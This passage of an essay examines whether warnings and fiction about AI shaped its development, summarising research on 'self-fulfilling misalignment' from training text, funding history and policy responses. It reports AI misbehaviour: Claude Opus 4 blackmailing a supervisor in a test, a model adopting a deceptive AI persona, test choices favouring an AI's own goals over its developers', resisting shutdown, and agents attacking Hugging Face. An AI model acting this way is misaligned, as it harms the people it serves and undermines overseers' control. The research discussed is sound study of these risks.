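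In a February 2023 post, linked from the forum list *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and it suited him to suggest that his critics shared the responsibility. But he was also there when the decision was made, and his 2015 email supports his account.

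Some of the money for safety also went to a laboratory that was building the technology. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a charity. If Oxford's $115 million total includes this grant, about a quarter of that total went to OpenAI. Musk gave $10 million for safety research, while OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

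The evidence that the warnings influenced the founders is therefore good, and most of it comes from the founders themselves. It is much less clear how much the warnings sped up AI as a whole. Google, Facebook and Baidu were all hiring AI researchers before OpenAI existed, and Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The very large investments came later, from companies that expected to make a profit. OpenAI probably brought some things forward, since its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made its rivals hurry, but nobody can say whether by months or years.

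In Bostrom's defense, he had argued against racing because he expected competitors to skimp on safety. The founders accepted his claims about how powerful the machine would be but drew a different conclusion. Describing an invention as the last one people would ever need to make always risked making some readers want to build it themselves, even if others wanted to stop it.

### Do stories about bad machines produce bad machines?

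The other charge of harm is that stories like Čapek's may lead AI systems to imitate the machines in them. Developers train language models to predict text, and that text includes many stories in which machines deceive and kill people. A model continuing a scene in which someone is about to switch off an AI may produce what usually happens in such scenes.

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he urged the leading companies to test for it and act quickly if the tests confirmed it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment that shows how it might work. Researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German.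 When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, as the statements had described.

Turner points out that models misbehave in ways suspiciously similar to those people had predicted online. He suggests that the predictions may have been right, that researchers may find only what they are looking for, or that models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. He told Transformer that this last idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

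Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first version was trained on ordinary internet text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the text, showing AIs behaving badly in dangerous situations in one version and well in the other. These documents imitated news reports, research papers and stories.

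They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered about two-thirds of the scenarios. The table shows the share of bad choices before the models had any training as assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
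|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, so what people write about AI does affect these models. But the added documents about bad AI did little harm, raising the rate by six points in the scenarios they covered and having no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so these averages may partly reflect guessing. The documents about good AI made far more difference, including in scenarios they had not covered.

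After further training as assistants, the models that had seen good documents still did best. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, those models made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training may correct a fault more easily when the model has seen clear examples of it. However, they did cause lasting harm when they added the bad documents only at a late stage.

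OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and published the results in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but none in safety. On multiple-choice questions they still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations, both copies trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the third. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. Whether the documents describe good or bad AI may matter less than whether a model is trained on documents about the problem at all.

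Anthropic's evidence concerns the blackmail test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened a supervisor. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model to use tools on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned from internet text and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. Consistent with this account, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

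They write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. The Next Web soon dropped that qualifier, presenting the guess as a finding in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Anthropic encouraged this by telling the public that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", as *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reported. That phrase covers news and research as well as novels.

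Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy by training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The remedy's success does not prove that stories about bad AIs had caused the blackmail. To show that, they would have had to remove the bad stories and train the model again, which they did not do.

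Another of their results suggests that developers can fix the problem with fairly little training data. They trained a model on conversations in which it advised people on their ethical dilemmas. About three million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Ten times as much text in which an AI simply refused to misbehave reduced the rate only to 15%, or to about 3% when the AI also explained its reasons.

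The charge therefore has some support, but the evidence mostly concerns writing about AI in general, and no one has tested fiction separately. In the clearest single case, Anthropic found during training that a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that safety researchers had published. Novelists have little reason to stop writing about hostile machines. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of other words. Developers also choose their training data and can leave stories out or add better ones, and if they do neither, that is a poor reason to blame Čapek.

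Models might also misbehave without any stories, because resisting shutdown helps with most goals. The model that had seen very little about AI still made the bad choice in 22% to 31% of the scenarios.

### From a request for research to a request to slow down

In 2015 Hawking and the other signatories asked for research but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading company paused. Musk signed that letter and set up an AI company, xAI, in the same month.

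The one-sentence statement about extinction followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised it, and Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed. Signing committed them to nothing, but politicians found it much harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction once the heads of the three leading laboratories had signed. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the next day that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. That November he held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an institute to test AI models.

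This is the strongest evidence that a warning influenced policy, since a government responded to it within a day and acted within months. But ChatGPT had come out only six months before the statement, and Sunak would surely have wanted some policy on AI even without the warning. The statement probably affected which dangers he discussed. Its influence had faded by 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress crime and national security.

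In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Common Dreams describes this as a call to slow down until there are enough safeguards, and reports that President Trump called the threats from AI a "hoax".

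Recent events explain the timing better than old warnings do. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry. The three men had believed in the danger for about ten years, but despite their warnings they all built the machines during that time and held back only after the machines caused trouble.

### R.U.R. in the press of 2026

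As the machines caused more trouble, journalists returned to Čapek. One of them, writing in Common Dreams, played Radius in a college production at 20 and now thinks the play accurately predicted the present crisis. He compares Domin's promise of a world without poverty with Musk's prediction that nobody will need money. He also compares the governments in the play that order Robot soldiers with an American senator who would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones.

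Those comparisons are good, but others are forced. He says Helena destroys the formula because the revolt alarms her, and leaves out her real reason, which is that humans are no longer being born. He also lists Altman's sentence about the greatest threat to humanity among technology leaders' worries "now", although Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed. The actual order of events is a better parallel with the play, because Domin's company also kept producing Robots after everyone had seen the danger.

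Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, reads *R.U.R.* as a play about economics. He wrote it for Fortune in November, when Tesla had begun to make humanoid robots and another manufacturer, Agility Robotics, had just gone public. He argues that each company that replaces its workers saves money and sees nothing wrong in its own accounts. The danger, an economy that no longer needs to pay people, is visible only in all the companies' accounts combined. Butler made this argument about competition and Busman repeated it, and it fits the first two acts better than any comparison with rogue software. Alexander also notes that most of the machines now replacing workers have wheels or arms, or are only software, and that humanoid robots are still mostly for show.

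The Czech weekly Respekt included the play in a special issue on AI. Its article *R.U.R. funguje i po sto letech* ("R.U.R. still works after a hundred years") compares technology billionaires to Čapek's characters. It argues that his revolutionary idea was mass production, because millions of Robots change a whole society, whereas the golem and Frankenstein's creature raised questions about one maker's morals.

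None of these articles shows that *R.U.R.* influenced anyone who builds or regulates AI. The writers started with the news and then found parallels in the play. But the articles do show that the play is still useful for discussing cheap labour, the main interest of two of the three. Most people forgot that theme once the Robots began to appear in metal breastplates.

### Better evidence of influence

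Private records from the time of a decision would be the best evidence of whether the warnings influenced it. Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence than later interviews because he wrote it to persuade Musk, not to impress the public. Historians would learn a lot from similar emails at DeepMind and from the drafts British officials exchanged in the summer of 2023.

Researchers could also use the translations of *Superintelligence*. The 31 editions came out over time, so they could check whether newspapers, grant-makers and parliaments in each country began to discuss loss of control soon after the local edition appeared, and compare them with those in countries still waiting for one. Publishers may have chosen countries that were already interested, so researchers would also have to look at the years before each translation. Distinctive phrases such as "treacherous turn" would be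 easier to trace to Bostrom than general worries about robots.

To test the effect of the stories, a developer could train two large models on the same text, with fiction about AI removed for one of them, and then put both through the blackmail and shutdown tests with working tools. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip for each of their small models, so only a large company could afford to run this experiment with a leading model.
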